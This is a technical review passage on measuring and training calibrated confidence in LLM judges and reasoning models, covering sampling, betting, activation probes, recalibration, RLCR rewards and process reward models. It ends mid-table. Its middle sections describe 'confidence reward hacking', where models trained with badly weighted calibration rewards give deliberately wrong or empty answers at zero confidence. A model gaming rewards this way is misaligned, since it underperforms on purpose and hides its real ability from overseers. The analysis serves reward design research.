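If a judge answers immediately, running it repeatedly is a slow way to estimate its token probability, and is useful only when that probability is hidden. A judge that reasons first is different. Once it has written an argument that the proof is wrong, the probability of "no" is close to 1, but another run might have produced another argument. Its overall probability of saying yes is

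$$P(\text{yes})=\sum_{\rho}P(\rho)\,P(\text{yes}\mid\rho),$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the lines of reasoning it might write. The share of "yes" over many runs estimates this sum.

The estimate is coarse when there are few runs. With ten runs and a true share of 0.7, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or about 0.14. Small risks are harder to estimate. If a judge would call a command dangerous in 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it will call the command safe in all ten, so a developer who wants to block at a 1% risk would need hundreds of runs. More runs don't help with an error that the judge makes every time.

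Developers can make fewer model calls by repeating the scoring only when the top answers are close. On 500 prompts with four candidate answers each, Landesberg found that scoring every answer five times raised the accuracy of the judge's choices from 48.4% to 51.4%, using 20 calls per prompt. Scoring each answer once and rescoring only the top two when their scores were close reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt.

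### Betting play money

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried to get confidence out of models through bets. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others predicted whether each answer would be correct. In half of the runs the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins and seeing the results after each of four rounds. Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, which could be chance ($p=0.089$). But larger bets were more often right:

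| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from changes between rounds. The predictors' average balance grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could bet more. Their accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Even if stake size were unrelated to accuracy within each round, pooling the rounds would make large bets look more accurate. Comparing each stake with the balance at the time would remove this effect.

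The predictors may also have learned something simple. Four of the answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A rule that ignores the questions and always predicts success for the first four models and failure for the other two would be right 86% of the time.

A stake is also hard to convert into a probability. At even odds, a bettor with credence $p$ expects to gain $2p-1$ coins per coin staked. A bettor that only maximises its expected balance should bet as much as allowed whenever $p$ is above one half, so credences of 0.6 and 0.95 can lead to the same stake. A more cautious bettor that maximises the expected logarithm of its money would stake a share $2p-1$ of it, which is half its money at a credence of 0.75. We can infer the credence from the stake only if we know which rule the bettor follows, and models don't follow one consistently.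 In one run, Qwen 3 Max bet a single coin on every prediction in the first round. In three other runs, models bet slightly more than they had.

### Probing the judge's activations

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations at some point. Fitting the weights requires judgements for which the right verdict is known. Radharapu and colleagues used the Brier score to fit probes that predict whether a judge's verdict was right from the activations at the last token of its output. They trained the probes on part of PPE, a collection of answer pairs, and tested them on the rest of it and on two other collections. The table shows the ECE averaged over six judges built on Llama and Qwen models.

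| Test set | Stated confidence | Vote of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench (hard, new) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench (easy, new) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probe is much better calibrated on the first three sets, but it hardly improves the ranking. On JudgeBench, its AUC was within 0.02 of that of stated confidence for five of the seven judges compared. For Llama 8B, its AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. So most of the probe's advantage seems to come from its training labels, which show how often the judge is right. The other methods had no such labels in the main comparison. Correcting the stated confidence with the same labels might have closed much of the gap.

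Gulati and Wunder tested ranking directly, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Linear versions did worse in every configuration they tried. They trained the network on about 7,000 labelled solutions for each model and problem set. The last column of the table gives the AUC of a probe trained on the other problem set.

| Judge | Problems | Token probability | Probe | Probe from other set |
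|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

When reviewers could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe found more errors than the token probability in all six cases. Even for Qwen on GSM8K, where the probe's AUC was slightly lower, it found 40% of the errors, compared with 31% for the token probability.

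The probe lost its advantage when it was transferred to the other problem set, where it did worse than the token probability in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in the models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. More worryingly, a detector that used only seven surface features, such as the solution's length and the number of digits in it, did better than both the probe and the token probability when transferred from GSM8K to Llama's MATH answers, with an AUC of 0.77. Gulati and Wunder also can't tell whether their probe detects errors or only the judge's belief that there is an error. If it detects only the belief, it would miss the same errors the judge misses.

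### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Any of these numbers can be recalibrated with labelled cases. A standard way is a logistic fit, a version of what statisticians call Platt scaling. If $r$ is the judge's raw probability and $p$ the corrected one, the fit assumes that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to give the lowest average log loss on the labelled cases. With $a=0$ and $b=1$ nothing changes. A value of $b$ below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and $a$ shifts them all up or down.

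Landesberg's token probabilities need a severe correction. In the highest bin, the average probability was 0.98 but the observed frequency was 0.61. In the lowest, the average was 0.03 and the frequency was 0.31. A curve through those two points has $a\approx-0.21$ and $b\approx0.17$, and it turns a raw 0.999 into 0.72. The raw value would have to be within a trillionth of 1 for the corrected value to reach 0.99. A developer who requires 99% confidence would therefore accept almost nothing from this judge, which is the right result given how often it was wrong.

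As long as $b$ is positive, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. Landesberg tested a more flexible correction on five judges: isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. The correlation between marks and reference labels rose by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best answer to a prompt. Adding answer length as a second input did change the ranking. The judges became slightly better at picking the best answer, but were wrong more often about which of two answers was better.

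A logistic fit has only two parameters, so a few hundred labels can give a reasonable curve through the middle of the range. Checking the extremes takes more labels, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate among the judge's most confident verdicts is below 1% requires about 300 such verdicts with no errors.

The fit also depends on the base rate. Suppose half of the labelled answers were correct, but 90% are correct in use. If the distributions of the judge's scores for correct and wrong answers stay the same, the odds of correctness are nine times higher at every score. A corrected score of 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) should then become 0.93 (13.5 to 1). This probably explains much of the probe's poor result on RewardBench, where the judges were right more often than on the probe's training data. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative and suggest that this may be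 desirable where false approvals do serious harm. But such a probe could be overconfident on cases harder than its training data.

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the findings seem to conflict only because the studies measure different things. Landesberg found that token probabilities were badly calibrated, and Gulati and Wunder found that they ranked answers fairly well. The same judge's probabilities can rank answers fairly well and still be badly calibrated.

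The results also depend on the model. On the same school-level problems, token probabilities had an AUC of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.70 for Llama. In the study by Radharapu and colleagues, votes over repeated runs tended to make Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, so a correction fitted to one model could worsen another's calibration.

An easy test can make a poor method look good, because judges tend to state high confidence whatever the case. On RewardBench, six judges were usually right, so their stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. On the harder JudgeBench, their ECE was 0.16. A developer who tested only on easy cases would wrongly conclude that stated confidence needs no correction.

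The studies also used different prompts. Radharapu and colleagues told their judges to discuss their uncertainty in words before giving a verdict, and found that this improved the stated numbers. Landesberg took token probabilities from a prompt that asked only for "A" or "B".

Whether the judge reasons before it answers matters most for token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder's judges gave their verdicts immediately. The judges in the JudgeBench comparison reasoned first, and a score based on the probabilities of the tokens they wrote had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.64. Kwok and colleagues also read their probabilities after the judge had analysed both attempts, but those probabilities still ranked the attempts usefully. After reasoning, a judge may still be able to express doubts on a 20-point scale that it would have to resolve to answer yes or no.

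## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers usually train a reasoning model on questions with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Admitting ignorance earns nothing, so even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about the benchmarks developers use to compare and select models, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test marked right or wrong, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate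 than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Some human exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of $L$ points, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a 3-point penalty, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking rule in each question so that the model can adjust. When they tried this on SimpleQA with rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by answering nothing.

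A right/wrong reward also doesn't correct a model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and then asked for its confidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but nearly all the stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. The ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of these confident answers were right. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The AUC was 0.50 both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, so the stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

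### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues propose a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

A correct answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.3 confidence, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its real chance $p$ of being right. That expected reward is $p-p(1-p)$, or $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model gains by finding an answer more likely to be right.

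In the HotpotQA experiment, the model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. It was trained on 20,000 questions. A third of them were missing one of the two paragraphs needed to answer, and another third were missing both. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training, and with a separate classifier that estimates the chance that the correctness-trained model's answer is right, based on that model's output.

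| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On other datasets the error was still 0.21, which is too large for anyone to use the model's stated confidences directly. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's average confidences in different answers to the same question also often added up to more than 1, even though only one answer could be right.

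Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of doubts. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the discussion, while the correctness-trained model still had an ECE of 0.34 with one. The gain varied between models. With the same training, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 under correctness-only training, while Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.36.

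On maths problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. A version first trained on 500 discussions of uncertainty written by another model had confidence scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.67. But its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised the accuracy to 49.8%.

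### When a deliberate mistake pays more

The reward works because the two terms have the right relative weights. Suppose a developer who cares more about calibration multiplies the Brier penalty by $k$. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of

$$p-kp(1-p).$$

For a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, the expected reward is 0.09 when $k=1$ and −0.12 when $k=2$. The model can instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. Its reward is then exactly 0, because the answer gets no credit and the confidence is perfectly accurate. This deliberate mistake has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below $1-1/k$, which is one half when $k=2$. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

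Training samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If honest attempts average −0.12 and one reply happens to be "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, that reply scores above average and becomes more likely, even if the model never worked out that it would score well.

If the reward has no correctness term, an honest attempt earns $-p(1-p)$, while a deliberate mistake stated with confidence 0 earns 0, which is higher unless the model is certain to be right. Damani and colleagues continued training a model that already answered well, using the Brier score alone as the reward. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

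### Rewards that remove this incentive

To see which rewards are safe, let $f(q)$ be the reward for a correct answer at stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that neither misreporting confidence nor answering worse can raise the expected reward if and only if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q}=-\frac{g'(q)}{q}\ge 0\quad\text{for all } q,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

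The equation makes the honest confidence a best report. An honest model expects $V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$, and when the equation holds, the slope of this curve is simply $f(p)-g(p)$. This is the extra reward for being right instead of wrong at the same confidence. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, the difference is smallest at zero confidence. So it is enough to check that an answer stated with no confidence at all earns at least as much when it turns out right as when it turns out wrong. (Strictly, $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as the confidence approaches 0.)

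With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a correct answer at zero confidence gets a reward of $1-k$ and a wrong one gets 0, so $k$ must be at most 1 to keep the model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. A log penalty doesn't prevent this at any weight, because the penalty for being right at zero confidence is infinite. With a log penalty of weight 1, a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 65%. Clipping confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203 lets a log penalty with a weight of about 0.19 prevent deliberate mistakes.

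There is also a neat connection to exams that penalise guessing. Consider an exam with threshold $t$, where a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$ and a blank earns 0. If a model that states confidence $q$ automatically sits every exam with a threshold below $q$, and we double the total, it receives

$$2\int_0^q(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad -2\int_0^q t\,dt=-q^2,$$

depending on whether it is right. This is exactly the RLCR reward. A deliberate mistake can't do better than an honest attempt here, because the honest model already leaves blank every exam on which it would expect to lose. Tan and colleagues show that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of such exams, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers that don't favour wrong ones.

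Training with a single fixed reward for abstaining is much less informative. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. The model learned only whether its confidence was above or below one half, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

### How often models find the exploit

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so that some questions lacked a paragraph required to answer them. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

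| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness − Brier ($k=1$) | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier ($k=2$) | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness − log penalty | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Brier score alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With $k=2$, accuracy was lower than under correctness-only training by 54% on the hard questions, 45% on the medium ones and 16% on the easy ones. This pattern makes sense, since giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is below one half. The log penalty makes giving up worthwhile on more questions, and accuracy fell further. A developer who tracked just overall accuracy could miss a model that gives up only on hard questions, because progress on easy ones might hide it.

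The formula doesn't predict every result. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, $k=2$ had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell to practically zero at every level, although the model should still have gained by attempting the problems it could usually solve. Training can reinforce giving up only if the model already gives up sometimes, which may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues don't establish when the exploit appears.

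Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log penalty. In a toy task, the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, a model trained with the log penalty reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. But those test questions came with both necessary paragraphs, so they were a poor test of whether the model gave up when one was missing.

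Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives extra weight to high thresholds and therefore penalizes overconfidence more heavily. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy on the easy problems from 53% to 33%, even though the model had no incentive to answer wrongly. The Brier version with $k=1$ kept accuracy on those problems at 51%.

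### Training only the number

Another way to prevent the exploit is to apply the calibration reward only to the text in which the model states its confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) trains models with a clipped log score and finds that this restriction can preserve accuracy. Damani and colleagues tested the idea with a Brier score on their correctness-trained model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUC was only 0.53, because the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not which questions it got right.

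Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their model answers and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100 as a single token. Instead of sampling one number and scoring it, they use the probability $\pi_i$ that the model gives to each number $i$ and compute the average Brier loss directly:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. If that chance is 66.7%, the model should always write 67. Spreading probability across several numbers raises the loss, because the loss equals the squared error of the average number plus the variance around it. A model that writes 60 and 80 equally often has a loss 0.01 higher than one that always writes 70.

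The models trained only on HotpotQA. The table gives their ECE before and after training, and the last two columns are averages over four datasets the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other sets before | Other sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

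The results depend heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, Llama became well calibrated, but Qwen's stated confidence was still off by 42 percentage points on average.

### Judges don't choose the answers they score

Confidence reward hacking, in which a model makes its answer worse so that its failure is easier to predict, concerns models that rate their own claims. A judge that only rates other models' answers can't change them. In its expected Brier loss, $(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$, where $r$ is the judge's stated probability and $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, the second term is therefore fixed before the judge reads anything. Developers can train such a judge on the Brier score alone, with no bonus for correctness. The exploit becomes possible again if the judge chooses what to rate. For example, a judge asked to list possible flaws in a proof and give each a probability could lower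 its loss by listing absurd flaws and rating them all at 0.

The separate classifier in the RLCR experiments was a judge of this kind. On HotpotQA it was nearly as good as the RLCR model's own confidence, with an AUC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07. For the maths-trained models, its AUC was 0.78 on maths but only 0.55 on other subjects, barely above chance, and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.33. The classifier gave its estimates without reasoning first, so a judge that reasons might transfer better.

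Damani and colleagues also tested whether a judge benefits from reading a model's discussion of its doubts. They trained classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on answers with and without such discussions, after removing the stated confidence. The discussions helped the two smaller classifiers but made little difference to the largest. A weak judge may therefore benefit from reading the doubts of the model it oversees, at least while that model has no incentive to mislead it.

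### Predicting how opinion divides

Some judgements have no single right answer. If 60% of people prefer reply B to reply A, a judge trained on the majority's choice learns to answer "B" and discards the disagreement. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train judges to predict the split instead. The judge estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer B, which should ideally equal the share of raters who do.

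The study compares two kinds of training data with about 50,000 labels each. The dense data has 5,000 pairs of replies with ten labels per pair, and the judge learns by imitation to state the share of labels that preferred B. The binary data has 50,000 pairs with one label each, and the judge learns by reinforcement from a Brier or clipped log reward. A single label is weak evidence of the split on one pair, but under a proper reward the judge still gets the highest expected reward by reporting how often B wins among similar pairs.

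The table gives three metrics: mean squared error against the share of ten labels, agreement with the majority, and expected calibration error (ECE). The rescaled judge uses token probabilities and a one-parameter version of the logistic correction from section 3.

| Judge | Gemma 2 9B: squared error | Agreement | ECE | Qwen 2.5 7B: squared error | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated after reasoning, untrained | 0.107 | 79% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72% | 0.169 |
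| Rescaled token probability | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74% | 0.153 |
| Dense labels | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 83% | 0.134 |
| Binary labels, log reward | 0.093 | 85% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82% | 0.147 |
| Binary labels, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 86% | 0.102 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both models. Its effect on calibration was less consistent. For Gemma, the ECE was no better than the untrained judge's, and simple rescaling did slightly better. Even the best squared error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Noise from using only ten labels accounts for at most a third of that squared error.

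Li and colleagues conclude that collecting one label on each of many pairs is better than collecting ten labels on each of a few. That may be right, but their comparison also changes the training method. Imitation rewards only the exact target text, so if the target is 0.7, an answer of 0.6 gets no more credit than 0.1, whereas under a Brier reward 0.6 is the better guess. Isolating the value of the extra pairs would require training on both datasets with the same reward.

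The trained judges also depended less on the order of the replies. B is whichever reply comes second, so an unbiased judge's probabilities for B before and after the replies are swapped should add up to 1. Untrained Qwen missed this by 0.31 on average when it reasoned first, and the Brier-trained version by 0.10. Part of this improvement probably comes from the training data, which included each pair in both orders.

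The main weakness is that the "raters" were one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters, so the split among them may differ from the split among real people. In a separate test with three human experts labeling each pair, the Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, versus 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge's verdicts carry over to people, but not that its probabilities do. When a claim has a right answer, predicting opinion is the wrong goal because most raters may be fooled, as with the hidden gap in section 2's proof.

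### Rewarding the verdict instead of a written number

A judge that answers with a single token already assigns a probability to each verdict, and training can change those probabilities directly. Suppose a group of claims looks the same to the judge and 70% of them are true. Under a right/wrong reward, answering "true" gets an average reward of 0.7 and answering "false" gets 0.3, so training pushes the probability of "true" toward 1. This is one way a right/wrong reward creates overconfidence.

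If we subtract the verdict's own probability from the reward, a judge that says "true" with probability $\pi$ earns on average $0.7-\pi$ for that verdict and $0.3-(1-\pi)$ for "false". Both are zero when $\pi=0.7$, so training stops at the calibrated probability.

The general identity is short. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability of verdict $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning changes the log-probability of each sampled verdict in proportion to its reward, so the average update is

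$$\sum_a \pi_a(c_a-\pi_a)\nabla\ln\pi_a=\sum_a(c_a-\pi_a)\nabla\pi_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(c_a-\pi_a)^2.$$

Rewarding "correct minus stated probability" therefore follows half the gradient of the Brier score, summed over the possible verdicts. (With two verdicts the squared errors are equal, so half the sum is the Brier score from section 2.)

The identity holds only if training treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. If a developer instead maximised the expected reward as a function of $\pi$, the best probability for these claims would be 0.6. If the judge wrote its probability as text and the reward were correctness minus that number, the judge would do best to write 0 every time.

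When the right verdict is known, a judge can be trained without sampling verdicts. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, design small models for an organisation's routine decisions, such as which office should handle a court letter, and train them directly on proper scores. They note that this reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the random variation from sampling. Suppose a judge gives "true" a probability of $\pi = 0.7$ when the claim is true. If it samples "true", the update is 0.43 times the gradient of $\pi$, and if it samples "false", the update is 1.0 times the gradient. Weighted by probability, these average 0.6, which the direct calculation gives every time. A judge that reasons before its verdict still needs sampling, because there are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up.

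## Confidence in the intermediate claims of an argument

The methods described so far assign one probability to a whole answer. If a judge gives a twenty-step proof a credence of 0.4, a reviewer can't tell whether one step is very doubtful or all of them are slightly doubtful, and has to read everything. If the judge gave a credence for each step instead, the reviewer would know which steps to check.

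As Meshkov describes, many evaluation tools already break an answer into statements, give each a yes or no, and report the share that passed. In one of Meshkov's examples, a medical assistant correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack but then recommends an ordinary doctor's appointment, although the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. Three of the four statements pass, and the resulting score of 0.75 is above a typical pass mark of 0.7. Listing three more correct symptoms would raise the score to 0.86.

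The average credence across an answer's statements estimates how much of the answer is right, but the probability that all of it is right can't exceed the credence in its least likely statement. If a judge gives four statements 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.03, the average is 0.75, but the whole answer has at most a 3% chance of being right.

The result also depends on how the tool splits the answer into claims. Meshkov's example is a sentence that says Paris was founded in the 3rd century BC and has been France's capital since 987. One split might include "Paris became the capital in 987", while another might include only "France had a capital in 987", which could be true even if the original sentence is false.

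### What a step's number is a probability of

A process reward model scores a partial solution after each step. Developers use the scores to reward good reasoning or to drop a failing attempt early. People often describe the score as the chance that the solution is still on track, but "on track" could mean several things.

| Claim | Typical question | What the probability depends on |
|---|---|---|
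| The step is valid | "Is step 7 correct?" | The problem and the steps up to 7 |
| The first error is here | "Which step contains the first error, if any?" | The whole written solution |
| The attempt will succeed | "Will the final answer be right?" | Also the model that continues, and how hard the rest is |
| The sentence is true | "Is this sentence factually correct?" | The facts |

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses the third meaning. It estimates the chance of success by having a model complete the same partial solution many times and counting the right answers. A stronger model would get a higher estimate from the same partial solution.

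Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* how far the validity of a solution's steps can differ from its chance of success. Their company, FuturixAI, built a judge that outputs probabilities directly. The judge marked the first wrong step in 800 failed maths solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The small model then restarted each solution four times from just before the marked step and four times from just after it, and succeeded 13.3% and 6.9% of the time respectively. With randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the judge was finding steps that made success less likely. But the small model sometimes succeeded even after the error, and it still failed about 87% of the time when restarted before it. A judge could reasonably give the steps before the error a high probability of being valid and a low probability of leading to the right answer.

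### From the steps to the conclusion

Suppose an argument has twenty steps and the judge gives each a 0.95 probability of being valid. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that all twenty are valid is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If the steps are either all valid or all invalid, perhaps because they all use the same lemma, the probability is 0.95. It could also be zero, if exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Given only the judge's twenty numbers, the probability that the whole argument is valid could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

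Most arguments lie in between. Suppose all 20 steps rely on one assumption that has a 0.96 chance of being true. If it is true, each step is valid with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each step still has a probability of about 0.95, but the whole argument now has a probability of $0.96\times0.99^{20}$, or about 0.79.

A judge can avoid this ambiguity by assessing each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are valid. If $V_k$ means that step $k$ is valid, then

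$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(V_k\mid V_1,\dots,V_{k-1})$$

holds however the steps depend on each other. Asking for the position of the first error works too. If a judge gives 0.6 to "no error", 0.3 to step 7 and 0.1 to step 12, its credence that the first eleven steps are all valid is 0.7, and for the whole argument it is 0.6. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their judge located first errors almost as well with this single question as with a separate question for each step.

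Small errors compound over a long argument. If the true conditional probability is 0.95 at every step but the judge reports 0.99, it is off by only 0.04 each time. Over twenty steps, this gives a 0.82 probability that every step holds, when the correct figure is 0.36.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so even an exact credence in the argument shouldn't be used as the credence in its conclusion. Suppose the argument has a 0.36 chance of being valid, and the conclusion has a 0.5 chance of being true if the argument fails. The credence in the conclusion should then be $0.36+0.64\times0.5$, or 0.68.

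### How well calibrated the steps are

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, on partial solutions by six other models. They compared its scores with how often the model that wrote each partial solution reached the right answer when continuing from it. To correct the scores, they retrained the reward model's output layer on solutions to 500 other problems to give low, middle and high estimates of the success rate. The table gives the ECE of the original scores and of the middle estimates after retraining. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a much harder contest.

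| Solver | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The uncorrected scores were mostly too high. Overestimates made up 97% of the squared error in the worst case, R1-Distill Qwen on AIME. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also measures overestimates separately, because they make a failing solution look sound.

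The corrected AIME figures make calibration look better than it is, because these solvers got between 0.4% and 14% of AIME problems right in a single attempt, and a model that predicts failure nearly every time therefore has a low ECE. When Park and colleagues gave every range of predictions equal weight, the error after correction was between 0.13 and 0.40. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.40.

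*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that a newer correction substantially improves on this one for process reward models that already rank solutions reliably.

Overconfidence matters when developers use the score to decide how many attempts to make. With a success rate $p$ per attempt, reaching a 99% chance of at least one right answer takes about $\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts, which is 7 for $p=0.5$ and 90 for $p=0.05$. A developer who trusts a score of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.05 stops after 7 attempts and has a 30% chance of success. On MATH500, the uncorrected scores led to about one attempt per problem, and Qwen2.5 Math 7B solved 80%, no more than it solved without them. With the cautious low estimate from the corrected model, Qwen made 15 attempts on average and solved 84%, close to the 85% it reached with 64 attempts on every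 problem.

Calibration looks much better when the claim is that a step is valid. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested three judges on 16,548 human-labelled steps from the ProcessBench collection. They corrected each judge with 100 labelled solutions of about five steps each.

| Judge | AUC | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
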